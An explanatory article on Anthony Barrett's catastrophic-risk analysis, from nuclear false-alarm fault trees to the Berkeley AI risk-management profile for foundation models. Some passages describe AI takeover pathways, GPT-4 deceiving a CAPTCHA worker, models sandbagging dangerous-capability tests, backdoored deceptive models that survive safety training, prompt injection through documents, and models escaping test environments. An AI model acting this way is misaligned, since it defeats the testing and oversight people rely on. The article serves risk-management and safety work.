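# Anthony Barrett's Work on Catastrophic Risk in AI Standards at UC Berkeley

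## Who is Anthony Barrett, and how did they analyse catastrophes before working on AI standards?

Anthony (Tony) Barrett is a risk analyst who studies global catastrophic risks, meaning events that could seriously harm or destroy civilization worldwide. Barrett co-founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) in 2011 and later worked on AI standards as a visiting scholar at the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (CLTC) at the University of California, Berkeley. There, Barrett and several colleagues proposed ways to include catastrophic risks in the US government's voluntary framework for managing AI risk. They then wrote detailed guidance for developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose AI models that many applications run on.

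Barrett holds a Ph.D. and a PMP, a professional credential in project management, and mentions in an online comment having once worked at a consulting firm. According to the researcher Seth Baum's undated announcement, *Tony Barrett Moves to Senior Advisor*, the nonprofit think tank GCRI began as a conversation between Barrett and Baum at the 2010 meeting of the Society for Risk Analysis. Barrett was GCRI's director of research, then moved to an advisory role when taking a US government job at the National Risk Management Center, part of the federal cybersecurity agency CISA.

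By October 2023 Barrett was a visiting scholar at CLTC and a senior policy analyst at the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), according to *Future Proof?*, a set of slides on AI standards (Barrett, 2023). Open Philanthropy funded some of this work, with a grant of $713,000 to BERI for work on risk frameworks and AI standards and a further grant to CLTC (Open Philanthropy, *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative AI Risk Management Frameworks*, 2024). The latest dated affiliation is from January 2025, when *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) listed Barrett at CLTC but noted that some affiliations might be former ones. PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) names six authors for CLTC's next profile, on AI agents, and Barrett is not among them.

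### Standards, NIST and the AI RMF

A technical standard is a document that sets out agreed terms, requirements or procedures, so that organisations can do a job in comparable ways and outsiders can check the result. A standard might specify the dimensions of a screw thread or describe how to run a process, such as finding and reducing risks. Companies usually adopt standards voluntarily, although a law or contract can make them compulsory.

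Committees write most standards, slowly and with outside help. In mid-2026, a US committee drafting a standard for managing frontier AI risks was inviting technologists, researchers and policymakers to contribute, according to ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). Medical devices, automated vehicles and aviation all have mature risk-management standards with well-developed terms and practices. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), AI standards fit frontier models less well because their drafters had earlier kinds of AI in mind and update them less often than companies update their safety frameworks.

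Standards also matter to lawmakers. In the 2023 slides, Barrett describes regulation as coming both from the top down, through the European Union's AI Act, and from the bottom up, through voluntary practice. Standards connect the two, and the Act leaves many important details to standards that nobody had yet written.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is part of the US Department of Commerce. It develops measurements, tests and guidance that others can use, but it does not regulate AI companies. In May 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced agreements to evaluate systems from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, as Carvao (2026) reports in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*.

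NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in January 2023. It is voluntary, and it divides the work into four functions:

- Govern: set policies and roles. Under Govern 2.1, for instance, an organisation documents who is responsible for which risks.
- Map: identify risks in context. Map 5.1 covers the likelihood and magnitude of each possible impact.
- Measure: assess the risks, starting with the choice of methods and metrics (Measure 1.1).
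- Manage: act on them. Manage 1.1 includes the decision whether development or deployment should go ahead at all.

The numbered items are subcategories. The framework is general because it has to work for a hospital's scheduling software as well as a chatbot. A profile adapts it to one kind of technology or use. NIST published its own profile for generative AI in July 2024, and the Berkeley profile covers foundation models.

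Map 5.1 is easy enough to follow for a failure that happens every week, but there is no record from which to compute the likelihood of a catastrophe that has never happened. Barrett had been working on that problem for years.

### False alarms and nuclear war

In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) estimated how likely the United States or Russia is to launch nuclear missiles in the mistaken belief that the other has attacked. They use "accidental" only for launches that happen without any order from leaders. Because there were no past cases to count, they built a fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to the combinations of events that could cause it. Its branches meet at OR gates, where any one branch is enough, and AND gates, where every branch has to occur. Engineers had long used fault trees for nuclear power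 plants, where meltdowns are rare but data exist on how often the parts fail.

The tree follows the American warning procedure, and the authors assume that Russia's is roughly equivalent. An alarm can climb through three levels:

1. One sensor system, say a satellite, reports a possible launch, and operators investigate.
2. A second system, say a radar, appears to confirm it, and a threat conference begins.
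3. Officers have high confidence in the warning and brief the president, who must decide whether to launch before incoming missiles could prevent a coordinated reply.

In calm times, an inadvertent war therefore requires a second-level false alarm, its promotion to the third level, and a decision to launch. In a crisis, leaders already half expect an attack, so the model also counts a first-level alarm as a second-level one if operators cannot explain it away before the time for a decision runs out. The model also includes nuclear terrorism that looks like an attack by the other state, but this adds far less to the risk than ordinary false alarms.

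To turn the tree into numbers, the authors treat each type of alarm i as arriving at random at a steady yearly rate x_i. They multiply that rate by the probability p_ij of every further condition on its branch, then add the branches:

x = Σ_i (x_i × ∏_j p_ij)

The chance of at least one launch in a year is 1 − e^(−x). The probability that a first-level alarm is still unresolved when a decision is due is e^(−w/y), where w is the time available for the decision and y is the average time operators need to resolve an alarm. A missile from a submarine close to the coast may leave almost no time. The probability would then be close to 1, so nearly every alarm in a crisis would still be unresolved when the decision was due.

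The data were sparse and old. US records for 1977 to 1983 show between 43 and 255 first-level alarms a year, and either zero or two second-level alarms. Barrett and colleagues knew of only one third-level event in either country, in 1995, when Russian warning systems detected a Norwegian research rocket. They put the chance of a crisis at 0 to 6 percent a year, with 2 percent most likely. The 2 percent figure is equivalent to counting the Cuban Missile Crisis as the only crisis in fifty years. The model assumes that a crisis lasts 13 to 30 days.

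For steps that had never gone wrong, the authors first treated every probability of failure from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then updated on the number of times the step could have failed but didn't. After n such cases, the average estimate is 1/(n + 2). This rule is reasonable, but it gives high estimates when the record is short, such as one in three after a single harmless event.

The computer model drew 10,000 sets of values from the input ranges. The authors ran it under two assumptions, because analysts disagree about whether leaders would ever believe a warning that arrived out of the blue. These are the estimates in their June 2013 preprint:

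| Annual probability of inadvertent war | War can start at any time (base case) | War can start only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Median | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| 90 percent range | 0.0002 to 0.07 | 0.00001 to 0.05 |

The mean estimate in the base case is one war in fifty years, and the rate halves if war can start only during a crisis. The ranges show the uncertainty better than the means do. The top of the range is 350 times the bottom in the base case and 5,000 times the bottom in the crisis-only case.

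Barrett and colleagues check their mean estimates against history, arguing that 37 years without an inadvertent war is grounds for rejecting a best estimate above 0.08 a year. This is a weak test, and they concede that many readers will find even 0.08 implausible. The model's own inputs allow a stricter one. The crisis probabilities average a little under 0.03 a year, so a mean of 0.01 a year for wars that begin in a crisis implies, allowing for rounding, roughly one inadvertent war for every two to five crises. That seems high, and the rule for failures nobody has seen is probably part of the reason. Barrett and colleagues say that some of their inputs are likely overestimates, that leaving failure modes out of the tree has the opposite effect, and that readers should put less weight on specific values than on ranges and trends.

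The comparisons between policies look more reliable, since many errors in the inputs affect both sides of a comparison. The base-case median would fall from 0.009 to 0.003 if both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, and to 0.005 if only one did. It would also fall to 0.005 if both countries kept their forces at a lower state of alert half the time.

Barrett returned to the subject alone in *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, a paper for the research organisation RAND. Barrett drew fault trees for two more routes to nuclear war: a conventional conflict near Russia that escalates by mistake, and a false signal in Russia's automated launch system, "Dead Hand". Barrett also wrote that the United States did not appear to have a consistently used method for assessing this risk.

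### What research into catastrophes is worth

Because these numbers are so uncertain, a funder with money for reducing catastrophic risk must decide whether to spend it now or pay first for research that narrows the ranges. In *Value of GCR Information*, Barrett (2017) set out a way to make that decision for all global catastrophic risks together.

The starting point is another fault tree, with "global catastrophe" at the top and an OR gate beneath it. If the hazards are independent and hazard j has probability p_j over some period, the probability that at least one of them strikes is

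p_total = 1 − ∏_j (1 − p_j)

Each factor (1 − p_j) is the chance of escaping one hazard, and their product is the chance of escaping them all. Three independent hazards of 1 percent each would give a combined risk of 2.97 percent, slightly less than their sum. Barrett acknowledges that independence is a strong assumption. An asteroid strike might set off a nuclear war, for example, and a fuller tree would need branches for such cases.

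Barrett compares options by cost-effectiveness, the reduction in the probability of a global catastrophe per dollar. Economists would normally convert the lives saved into dollars and compare benefits with costs. Barrett does not, because published values for preventing a global catastrophe run from $10 billion to infinity, and the result would depend mostly on which value was used. Barrett instead counts an event as either a global catastrophe or not, and treats all catastrophes as equally bad, so the value of preventing one cancels out of every comparison.

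The price of research comes from the same quantity. Suppose the best option before research costs c_b and cuts the annual probability of catastrophe by r_b, while the best option after research costs c_a and cuts it by r_a. Research is worth buying up to the price w at which the whole package, research included, is no more cost-effective than acting straight away:

r_b / c_b = r_a / (c_a + w)

Solving for w and averaging over the uncertainty gives Barrett's formula:

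value of research = E[c_b × (r_a / r_b) − c_a]

In a toy example with invented numbers, the best option before research costs $100 million and cuts the annual risk by one in a million. Researchers then find an option at the same price that cuts it by three in a million. The formula gives $100 million × 3 − $100 million, so the research was worth up to $200 million. If the funder paid that much for the research and $100 million for the new option, the total would be $300 million for a cut of three in a million, which is the original rate of $100 million for each one-in-a-million cut.

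The toy case works because its numbers are fixed, but the derivation in Barrett's appendix has a gap when they are uncertain. Barrett moves averages in and out of fractions on the grounds that the operations are linear and that costs and probabilities are uncorrelated, but division is not linear. If a cut is equally likely to be 1 or 3 units, the reciprocal of its average is 1/2, while the average of the two reciprocals is 2/3. The formula is therefore only approximate when the numbers are uncertain, which is when there is something to research, and it can be badly wrong when r_b may be close to zero. Barrett also leaves out budget limits. The main calculation assumes that research removes all uncertainty, so its result is an upper limit on what to spend.

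Barrett compares tracking and deflecting asteroids with storing a year's food for all of humanity. The asteroid program costs $7.5 billion over thirty years and helps only against asteroids that astronomers can see coming. The food costs $1,800 billion and would help after any comet or asteroid impact and after a nuclear war. If nuclear war is left out of the analysis, the asteroid program is more cost-effective with probability 0.999. Including nuclear war makes food storage more cost-effective with probability 0.8 and raises the value of perfect information from $400 million to $2 billion. Barrett uses this example to argue for studying catastrophic risks together, because an asteroid specialist and a nuclear specialist working separately could both do careful analysis and still recommend the wrong measure.

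The example also depends heavily on one rough input. Barrett calls the nuclear figure "extremely simple", and its upper limit of 0.001 a year is a twentieth of the mean in the 2013 model. The two figures measure slightly different things, since a launch might not lead to a global catastrophe, and the paper does not convert one to the other. A higher nuclear figure would favour food storage even more.

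### Six conditions for a superintelligence catastrophe

In the same year Barrett applied fault trees to AI. Barrett and Baum (2017), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, considered one kind of disaster. People build a "seed" AI that can improve its own hardware or software, successive versions become far more intelligent than humans in all respects, and the result gains enough of an advantage to take control of the world and causes a catastrophe. An AND gate joins six conditions, so that every one of them must hold:

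1. Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible.
2. Someone creates a seed AI.
3. Containment fails, meaning that nothing stops the AI from gaining a decisive advantage over humanity.
4. Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail.
5. The AI does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters the AI from acting on unsafe goals.

Most of these conditions were in dispute. Some philosophers doubted the first, and some researchers thought that a sufficiently intelligent mind would become cooperative by itself, in which case the fifth would not hold. Barrett and Baum did not take sides. The AND gate was useful to them because blocking any one condition prevents the outcome, so people who disagree about the fifth can still work on blocking the third.

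They attached five kinds of intervention to the tree. Review boards would assess research projects and could steer money away from dangerous ones, much as US health officials already reviewed risky biomedical research. A second intervention is to encourage safety research. The third is to enhance human abilities so that people can keep pace with a slowly improving AI. Confinement would build restrictions into the AI system, for instance by letting it do nothing except answer questions, and enforcement would use some AIs to stop others from gaining a decisive advantage. The authors note weaknesses as they go: a board in one country may have no say over projects in another, and could miss secret ones anywhere. In the diagrams all five interventions act on only three of the conditions, namely the creation of a seed AI, containment, and human efforts at safe goals. (The authors did not mean the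 selection to be complete.)

Unlike the nuclear model, the superintelligence model contains no probabilities. Barrett and Baum considered many of the quantities highly uncertain and thought that estimating them rigorously would take a great deal of further research. They had at least seven years of alarm counts for nuclear war, but no counts for superintelligence. In places they also did not know how the parts of the tree were connected. For example, they did not know whether safe goals would require measures both before and while the AI improved itself, or whether either would be enough, so they labelled that gate "AND/OR?".

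Without numbers, the tree can show where a catastrophe might be stopped but not how likely the catastrophe is. If, for illustration, each of the six conditions has an even chance of holding once the earlier ones do, the probability of catastrophe is 1.6 percent. If each chance is 90 percent, the probability is 53 percent. Informed people could have defended either set of inputs in 2017, so a single figure would have mainly reflected the judgement of the person who chose it.

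Barrett and Baum called quantification an important task for future work. A companion chapter, Barrett and Baum (2017), *Risk Analysis and Risk Management for the Artificial Superintelligence Research and Development Process*, describes how an analyst might do it. Where data are missing, the analyst has to question experts, and should ask for probability distributions instead of single dates. Experts' forecasts about AI had a poor record, so Barrett and Baum proposed dividing the work. People who know AI would decide the structure of the model, including which technical steps must come first, and specialists in technological forecasting would estimate how much time and money such steps usually take.

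## How did Barrett and colleagues try to get catastrophic risk into NIST's framework?

NIST spent about eighteen months developing the AI RMF. It asked for public input in July 2021 and published a concept paper that December. Two drafts followed in March and August 2022, according to NIST's web page *AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), and the first version came out in January 2023. Barrett and a changing group of Berkeley researchers answered all four requests for comment. In an online comment in spring 2022, Barrett called the framework and related standards "my main focus".

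### Four rounds of comments

In the first response, UC Berkeley (2021), Barrett and five colleagues asked NIST to treat global catastrophes as one of three kinds of risk to society, alongside threats to democracy or security and harm to people's rights and wellbeing. They also argued that a company will miss important risks if it studies only a system's intended use, because a language model such as GPT-3 can do many tasks that its developers never planned. In a table sent with the response, Barrett, Gilbert and colleagues (2021) explained that organisations overlook rare disasters because they look too unlikely or seem to be somebody else's responsibility, and because the available guidance deals better with common failures. Barrett's former colleague Baum raised low-probability, high-severity risks in a separate submission for GCRI.

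NIST was receptive, and its *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* (2021) mentions "catastrophic risks to society". It recommends attention to the combined risk from unlikely, high-consequence events and to the alignment of increasingly powerful systems. In its *FLI Response to NIST Concept Paper* (2022), the nonprofit Future of Life Institute welcomed the paper as a step in the right direction. But NIST also wanted "actionable guidance that is broadly adoptable", and a mention of catastrophic risk gives a product team no specific steps to follow. The framework's initial draft of March 2022 had no clear equivalent of the concept paper's passage.

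Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022), in *Response to NIST AI RMF Initial Draft*, asked NIST to put catastrophic risk back into the framework. They pointed out that NIST already used the word "catastrophic" elsewhere. Its cybersecurity framework refers readers to a catalogue of security controls, which in turn refers them to SP 800-30, a risk assessment guide with a rating for a "catastrophic adverse effect". They also objected to a sentence in the draft about responding to new risks as they emerge. They wrote that adapting as you learn is often sensible but is not enough for a known hazard whose effects would be irreversible.

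Meanwhile Barrett and three of the other Berkeley researchers were writing the guidance themselves. Dan Hendrycks was then a doctoral student in machine learning, and Jessica Newman and Brandie Nonnecke were policy researchers. The four assumed that NIST might not have the resources to write detailed guidance on catastrophic risks, so in *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) they drafted passages that it could insert into its framework. The paper began as a working paper with a form for reviewers to comment on the recommendations. They posted it in June 2022, revised it in September to match NIST's second draft, and revised it again in February 2023. The last version has footnotes linking the recommendations to numbered subcategories of the finished framework.

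In UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022), the group proposed two ways to include this material in the Playbook, a companion to the AI RMF that suggests actions for each subcategory. NIST could list the paper as a reference, or it could go further and copy in several pages of text, which the group reprinted for that purpose.

### Why voluntary guidance might matter

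The AI RMF is voluntary, but Barrett and colleagues thought it was worth influencing because it would become part of "soft law", norms and guidance that are not legally binding but that courts, insurers or regulators may come to expect.

If an AI system recommends a wrong dose and the patient sues, the patient's lawyer can argue that the developer did not take due care because it skipped a step in the AI RMF. An insurer could ask about the same step before selling the developer a policy. A regulator may also require a whole industry to follow an existing standard, which makes voluntary guidance binding.

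The evidence cited for the first route is thin. It is NIST's own description of how companies can use its cybersecurity framework to demonstrate due care, rather than a court ruling or an insurance contract. Liability also works best when the victims can sue and the company can pay, but the damage from a global catastrophe could far exceed any company's assets. In 2021 Barrett and colleagues themselves wrote of "substantial challenges" in addressing risks to society through a voluntary framework, and suggested combining it with other measures, such as structured audits and certification before deployment in high-risk settings.

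### What a recommendation had to satisfy

The 2022 paper uses ten criteria for deciding what to propose for the first AI RMF, several of which would make NIST's job easier. For example, each piece of guidance had to be small and separable from the others, so that NIST could reject one and keep the rest. It also had to draw on sources that outside reviewers were likely to accept, and avoid unreasonable costs or limits on beneficial innovation.

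Another criterion was compatibility with enterprise risk management, the process many companies and agencies use to track all their major risks together, from fraud to a failed supplier. Organizations can apply guidance that fits this process using their existing staff, meetings and documents. A separate process for catastrophes would need its own budget, which a company could easily cut.

Guidance also had to be "measurable or at least documentable". Barrett and colleagues wanted users to measure risks where they could, ideally by estimating probabilities and consequences. Where they could not, the guidance should let them record that they had followed a specific practice, in a form that someone else could check. Barrett and colleagues note that the US Chamber of Commerce had similarly asked NIST for reasonable steps to address unmeasurable risks without holding back innovation.

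Barrett and colleagues also intended the guidance to stay usable for about ten years without doing more harm than good. They assumed that NIST would update the AI RMF, and that users would adopt the update, about every ten years. This was cautious, since NIST had updated its cybersecurity framework after four years. Such a long period is a reason to describe features of AI systems, such as use across many essential services, instead of setting limits tied to the models of 2022.

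Barrett and colleagues did not apply their criteria as strictly as they had stated them. Their rule was to recommend guidance for the first AI RMF only if it met every criterion. In their results, they write that the guidance appears to meet "many key criteria" and that they kept the others "in mind". The others include fit with enterprise risk management, being measurable or documentable, and the ten-year test. They asked reviewers about all of these, but the paper includes their questions but not the answers.

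### The four areas of guidance

The guidance starts with unintended uses and misuses. A team first lists other beneficial uses of its system by brainstorming, reading about similar systems and looking at what competitors do. It then lists ways people could misuse the system, drawing on catalogues of known attacks and on red-teaming (deliberately looking for a system's dangerous abilities and weaknesses). "Misuse" here includes honest mistakes. For each case, the team records whether someone could attack the system or use it to attack something else. Security staff help identify misuses, and marketing and sales staff help identify beneficial uses because they may know what customers want to try. The team repeats the search for misuses at every major stage of the system's life and at least once a year. Finally, it decides which uses to forbid and which need extra controls.

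The second area widens an organisation's risk assessment to cover harm to society, such as damage to critical infrastructure or democratic institutions. Barrett and colleagues tell users not to focus only on the most likely scenarios, and not to drop a scenario just because they cannot yet measure its probability or size. They also appeal to companies' self-interest by pointing out that a disaster for society could damage a company's reputation and sales or expose it to legal claims.

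Third, Barrett and colleagues address human rights, taking their questions from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and their procedures from the United Nations' guiding principles for business. A company might ask how a system could affect the right to privacy or to decent work. It then acts on the harms it finds and gives people a way to seek a remedy. Barrett and colleagues include human rights partly because governments have spent decades agreeing on what terms such as "non-discrimination" mean, and partly because catastrophes often hurt disadvantaged people most.

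The fourth area is reporting. By deployment, a company tells customers and other affected parties about the risk factors it has found, including those that could lead to catastrophe. It leaves out details of misuse that would help an attacker, and it can keep risks to its own operations internal. After an incident, it reports what happened using the categories of a public database of AI incidents.

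### The impact scale

To rate how bad an event could be, the authors borrowed a five-level scale from SP 800-30, NIST's guide to assessing risks to information systems. They kept the wording almost unchanged, which made the scale familiar to security staff and hard for NIST to dismiss. In short, the levels are:

| Level | Expected effect on the organisation, individuals or society |
|---|---|
| Very high | Several severe or catastrophic effects |
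| High | One severe or catastrophic effect, such as loss of a primary function, major financial loss, or deaths or life-threatening injuries |
| Moderate | A serious effect, such as a significant loss, or significant injuries that do not threaten life |
| Low | A limited effect, such as minor damage or minor harm to individuals |
| Very low | A negligible effect |

Their main addition comes under "high": a list of catastrophic-risk factors, features of an AI system that could lead to severe harm to society.

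- Correlated failures: many essential services depend on the same system, so one weakness can make them fail together.
- Other systemic effects: small harms add up over time, or problems make each other worse. Even a rare event becomes likely if people wait long enough. A 1 percent chance each year is a 26 percent chance over thirty years.
- Correlated bias: the same unfair error affects a large part of the population.
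- Many high-impact uses: the system is general enough for people to use or misuse it in ways its developer did not intend. The authors include systems that could help to improve the most advanced AI, for instance by writing code.
- Mis-specified goals: the system pursues a crude substitute for what its designers want. A social media algorithm that maximises engagement may learn to recommend extremist content.

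These factors are useful prompts because an engineer can often recognise them without forecasting a disaster. But the scale is coarse at the top. An accident that kills one person can rate "high", and one that also bankrupts the developer can rate "very high", the same as the collapse of civilization. The fourth factor applies to nearly every foundation model. As Barrett and colleagues intended, it separates these models from narrow tools such as an invoice sorter, but it gives a developer little help in deciding which of its foundation models is the most dangerous.

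### An example: one model in many hospitals and utilities

In a hypothetical case, a developer sells a language model for summarising documents. Hospitals use it for patient notes, and water and power companies use it for maintenance logs.

1. The team looks for other uses and finds that nurses have started asking the model about doses, and that engineers ask it which alarms to deal with first. It also lists misuses. An outsider could hide instructions in a document that the model will read, which is an attack on the system. A criminal could ask the model to find weak points in a power company's network, which is an attack using the system. A tired nurse could trust a wrong answer, which is an accident.

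2. The team rates the impact of each case. A hospital looking only at its own wards might rate a faulty update "moderate", because its staff could manage without the model for a day. The developer has to consider every customer at once. Suppose that ten hospitals use ten unrelated systems, each of which fails on one day in a hundred. All ten would fail on the same day with a probability of 1 in 10^20. If they share one model and one flaw, the figure could be as high as 1 in 100. This is a correlated failure across essential services, so the team rates it "high", or "very high" if it expects both deaths and a loss of water or power.

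3. The team enters the case in its risk register, a running list of an organisation's risks and what it is doing about them. The entry names the person responsible and gives the rating, the planned response and the date of the next review. The response might be to send each update to a few customers first and to require hospitals to keep a manual procedure. If the team has no basis for estimating the probability of a dangerous flaw, it writes that down and keeps the entry.

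4. The team also records events that will trigger a new assessment before the next review. The 2022 paper suggests two kinds: monitoring shows that a safeguard is not working, or AI capabilities arrive earlier than expected. Here the first might be a drill in which a hospital cannot find its manual procedure, and the second a new model that can operate the power company's software as well as read its logs.

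5. The developer tells its customers that they all depend on the same model, without publishing the hidden instructions that would mislead it.

A single hospital could not do the second step well because it does not know who the other customers are. The 2022 paper therefore assigns each task to whichever company is much better informed or equipped to do it. The original developer assesses risks in the underlying model, and the companies that build on it assess their own applications.

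### What the authors left for later

Barrett and colleagues put topics that needed more research into a roadmap for later versions of the AI RMF. Three were properties that nobody yet knew how to measure reliably: how well a system's goals match its designers' intentions, its generality (the breadth of tasks it can be used for), and its potential for recursive improvement, for example by rewriting the code that trains it. UC Berkeley had proposed a test of generality in 2021, ideally one that would be quick and cheap for the many narrow systems and still identify the few general ones. The impact scale already included goals and recursive improvement among its factors, so companies were supposed to flag both before anyone could tell them how to measure them.

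The largest item was a profile for general-purpose AI, which the Berkeley group later wrote itself. Barrett and colleagues divided AI systems into a few large general-purpose models, applications built on those models, and many small, narrow systems. Developers of the large models would bear most of the costs, and developers of the small systems could ignore the profile. Barrett and colleagues also suggested some of its content. Developers might no more than triple the computing power used for training in one step, then test the result for unexpected abilities before going further. They might install off-switches in data centres before training begins. They might also refuse to build systems that could cause physical harm if there was a substantial chance that the systems had the wrong goals and nobody could detect it.

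### Checking the process instead of estimating the risk

The NIST concept paper defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and its consequences. Barrett had used fault trees to estimate the probability of nuclear war. The 2022 guidance recommends such estimates where possible but does not require them. Even without an estimate, an auditor can check the developer's process. In the example, an auditor can confirm that the developer searched for misuse, involved its security staff, rated the impact and reviewed the entry on time.

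The advantage is that severe risks stay on the register even when nobody can measure them. The group defended this in its comments on the second draft. NIST had changed two subcategories so that companies would measure and respond only to "the most significant risks", and UC Berkeley asked it to restore the broader wording because an organisation should decide what to do about every risk it has identified. The group also asked NIST to add "and magnitude" to a passage in the draft Playbook that mentioned only the likelihood of impacts. A company that looks at likelihood alone will spend its time on everyday errors. If it had to supply a number for every risk, it could choose a tiny one for a catastrophe and take no further action, and that number would be hard to refute without any record of past cases.

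The drawback is that the register does not show how large these risks are. Suppose two entries are both rated "high" with no probability given. If the first event has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year and the second has a one-in-a-million chance, a safeguard that halves either risk for the same price is a thousand times more cost-effective against the first. Barrett's own method for comparing ways to prevent catastrophes requires this information. Barrett and colleagues knew that ratings omit it, and suggested that developers of general-purpose AI also estimate possible deaths or lost years of healthy life. Those estimates would help separate the most severe consequences, which the scale groups together, but would not show how probable they are.

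An auditor who checks the process also cannot tell whether the response is good enough. The AI RMF lets an organisation respond to a risk by accepting it, so a company could find a catastrophic risk, record it properly, accept it and continue its work. The second draft contained a stronger rule, which the Berkeley group urged NIST to keep. Under this rule, development and deployment should stop safely where "catastrophic risks are present", until the organisation has sufficiently reduced them. Applying it requires someone to decide when a risk counts as present. Most developers of foundation models would have to stop if every "high" rating counts. If only likely catastrophes count, the company still has to judge the probability, and the guidance doesn't require it to record that judgement.

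## What does the Berkeley profile ask developers of foundation models to do?

In 2022 the Berkeley group put off the large task of adapting the AI RMF for developers of general-purpose models. It published Version 1.0 of the resulting profile in November 2023 and Version 1.1 in January 2025. The profile gives companies that train the largest foundation models additional advice under the AI RMF's subcategories. It sets nine steps as the minimum, including deciding whether to go ahead with a model.

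### Why the advice starts with the underlying model

Many legal requirements for AI apply to particular industries and uses. In *Response to NIST Request for Information Related to the AI Executive Order*, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2024) argue that this approach can overlook the company that trains the foundation model. A firm that builds a hospital application on someone else's model can check how well the application summarises patient notes. But it usually can't inspect the training data, and it gets the model only after training is over. If the model has developed an unplanned ability, the company that trained it is better placed to notice and respond.

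Govern 2.1 keeps the 2022 paper's rule of assigning each risk task to the company best placed to do it. Application builders should report serious flaws to the original developer. A firm that trains the model further on its own data should consider following some of the guidance for original developers, because the extra training can give the model new abilities.

The rule also covers models that a company never plans to release. Barrett and colleagues define general-purpose models almost as the EU's AI Act does, except that the Act excludes models used for research. They include these models because anyone with access to a model could misuse it, even if it never leaves the company.

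### How the group wrote the profile

Developing and testing Version 1.0 took over a year. The group held online workshops and interviews, posted drafts for public comment, and received input from more than 100 people. It also borrowed from companies' existing practices. OpenAI, for example, had listed possible misuses of its language model GPT-2 in 2019, and the developers of the open model BLOOM released it under a licence that forbids several kinds of misuse. Such precedents show that developers can take these steps, but not that the steps work. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that best practice was still at an early stage and that they ultimately relied on their own judgement.

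CITRIS's *Policy Lab helps craft new standards on AI risks, ethics* describes Version 1.1 as the first annual update. Several of its additions concern models that might mislead the people testing them:

- Deception: in one test, an early version of GPT-4 got a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that keeps bots off websites, by claiming to have a vision impairment. The testers had given the model the goal of gaining power but had not told it to lie.
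- Situational awareness: a model may know that it is an AI, and whether it is in a test or in real use.
- Sandbagging: a model may underperform on purpose when someone tests it for dangerous abilities.

These matter most in combination, because a model that recognises a test and underperforms in it could look harmless until after its release. Finding the problem may not be enough to fix it. Barrett and colleagues cite an experiment in which Anthropic researchers deliberately used hidden triggers to make models deceptive, then could not remove the behaviour with standard safety training. The group had no reliable measure of situational awareness to recommend, so it left that for a future version.

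### The nine steps

| What the developer does | AI RMF subcategory |
|---|---|
| Uses the results of the other steps to decide whether to go ahead with each major stage | Manage 1.1 |
| Takes responsibility for the risk tasks it is best placed to do | Govern 2.1 |
| Sets limits on the risks it will accept | Map 1.5 |
| Identifies foreseeable uses, misuses and impacts | Map 1.1 |
| Identifies whether the model could cause severe or catastrophic harm | Map 5.1 |
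| Uses red-teaming to look for dangerous abilities and weaknesses | Measure 1.1 |
| Tracks important risks even if it cannot yet measure them | Measure 1.1 and 3.2 |
| Reduces risks throughout the model's life | Manage 1.3, 2.3 and 2.4 |
| Reports risks to people inside and outside the organisation | Govern 4.2 |

Suppose a company plans to train a model that writes software and uses a web browser, and hopes to let anyone download it later. During planning, the company lists foreseeable uses and misuses (Map 1.1). Customers might use the model to fix bugs, while criminals might use it to write malware or mass-produce disinformation.

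### Setting limits before training

The developer also decides in advance which risks it would refuse to accept (Map 1.5). Here the profile relies on a passage in NIST's AI RMF that gives three examples of unacceptable risk: significant harm is imminent, severe harm is already happening, or "catastrophic risks are present". In such cases the developer should safely stop work on the model, and any use of it, until it has the risks under control. The Berkeley group had urged NIST to keep this rule.

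The passage leaves open when such a risk counts as present, but Barrett and colleagues offer a more usable test. A company's limits should rule out risks with a "substantial probability" of a severe or catastrophic outcome that the company has not adequately mitigated. The company in the example therefore has to judge how bad an outcome would be, how likely it is, and how well the safeguards work. It has good reason to stop if a catastrophe is likely and the safeguards are weak, but the mere possibility of one would be a poor reason, because someone can imagine a catastrophe involving almost any foundation model.

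The company can express its limits as numbers, descriptions or both. For the most advanced models, Barrett and colleagues suggest leaving a margin of safety between the limit and the worst plausible failure, as engineers do in other fields. If the company thought a model able to complete half the tasks in a hacking test would be too dangerous to release, it might set its limit at a third, because the finished model may have abilities the testers missed.

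The profile gives the example of AI agents, which are systems that take actions in pursuit of a goal. As in the 2022 roadmap, a company should not build a potentially harmful system if there is a substantial chance that it has the wrong goals and nobody can detect this. If a developer cannot check a powerful agent's goals, that is a reason not to go ahead, and the developer cannot treat the lack of evidence of a problem as reassurance.

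Each company still decides what "substantial" and "adequately" mean, and a company that has already spent heavily on a model has an obvious reason to interpret both words in its own favor. Setting the limits before training helps, especially if outsiders can compare them with what the company later does. But the Berkeley team did not think voluntary limits were enough. In *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems?*, published by Tech Policy Press, they called for standards that include criteria for unacceptable risk, for laws making those standards mandatory, and for regulators with the authority and resources to enforce them.

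### Features that could lead to catastrophe

Under Map 5.1, Barrett and colleagues list features of a model that could lead to severe or catastrophic harm. They keep the factors from their 2022 impact scale, such as correlated failures and mis-specified goals, and add others that are more specific to foundation models:

- Damage to trust or democracy, for instance when people use a model to produce false images and text on a large scale.
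- Direct physical harm, for instance through control of a robot.
- Economic disruption, if AI replaces jobs faster than good new ones appear.
- Manipulation or deception that leads people to take harmful actions.
- Agency, meaning that the system plans and acts towards a goal, perhaps over a long period and with little instruction.
- Loss of control, for instance if a model escapes a restricted test environment and copies itself to another computer.

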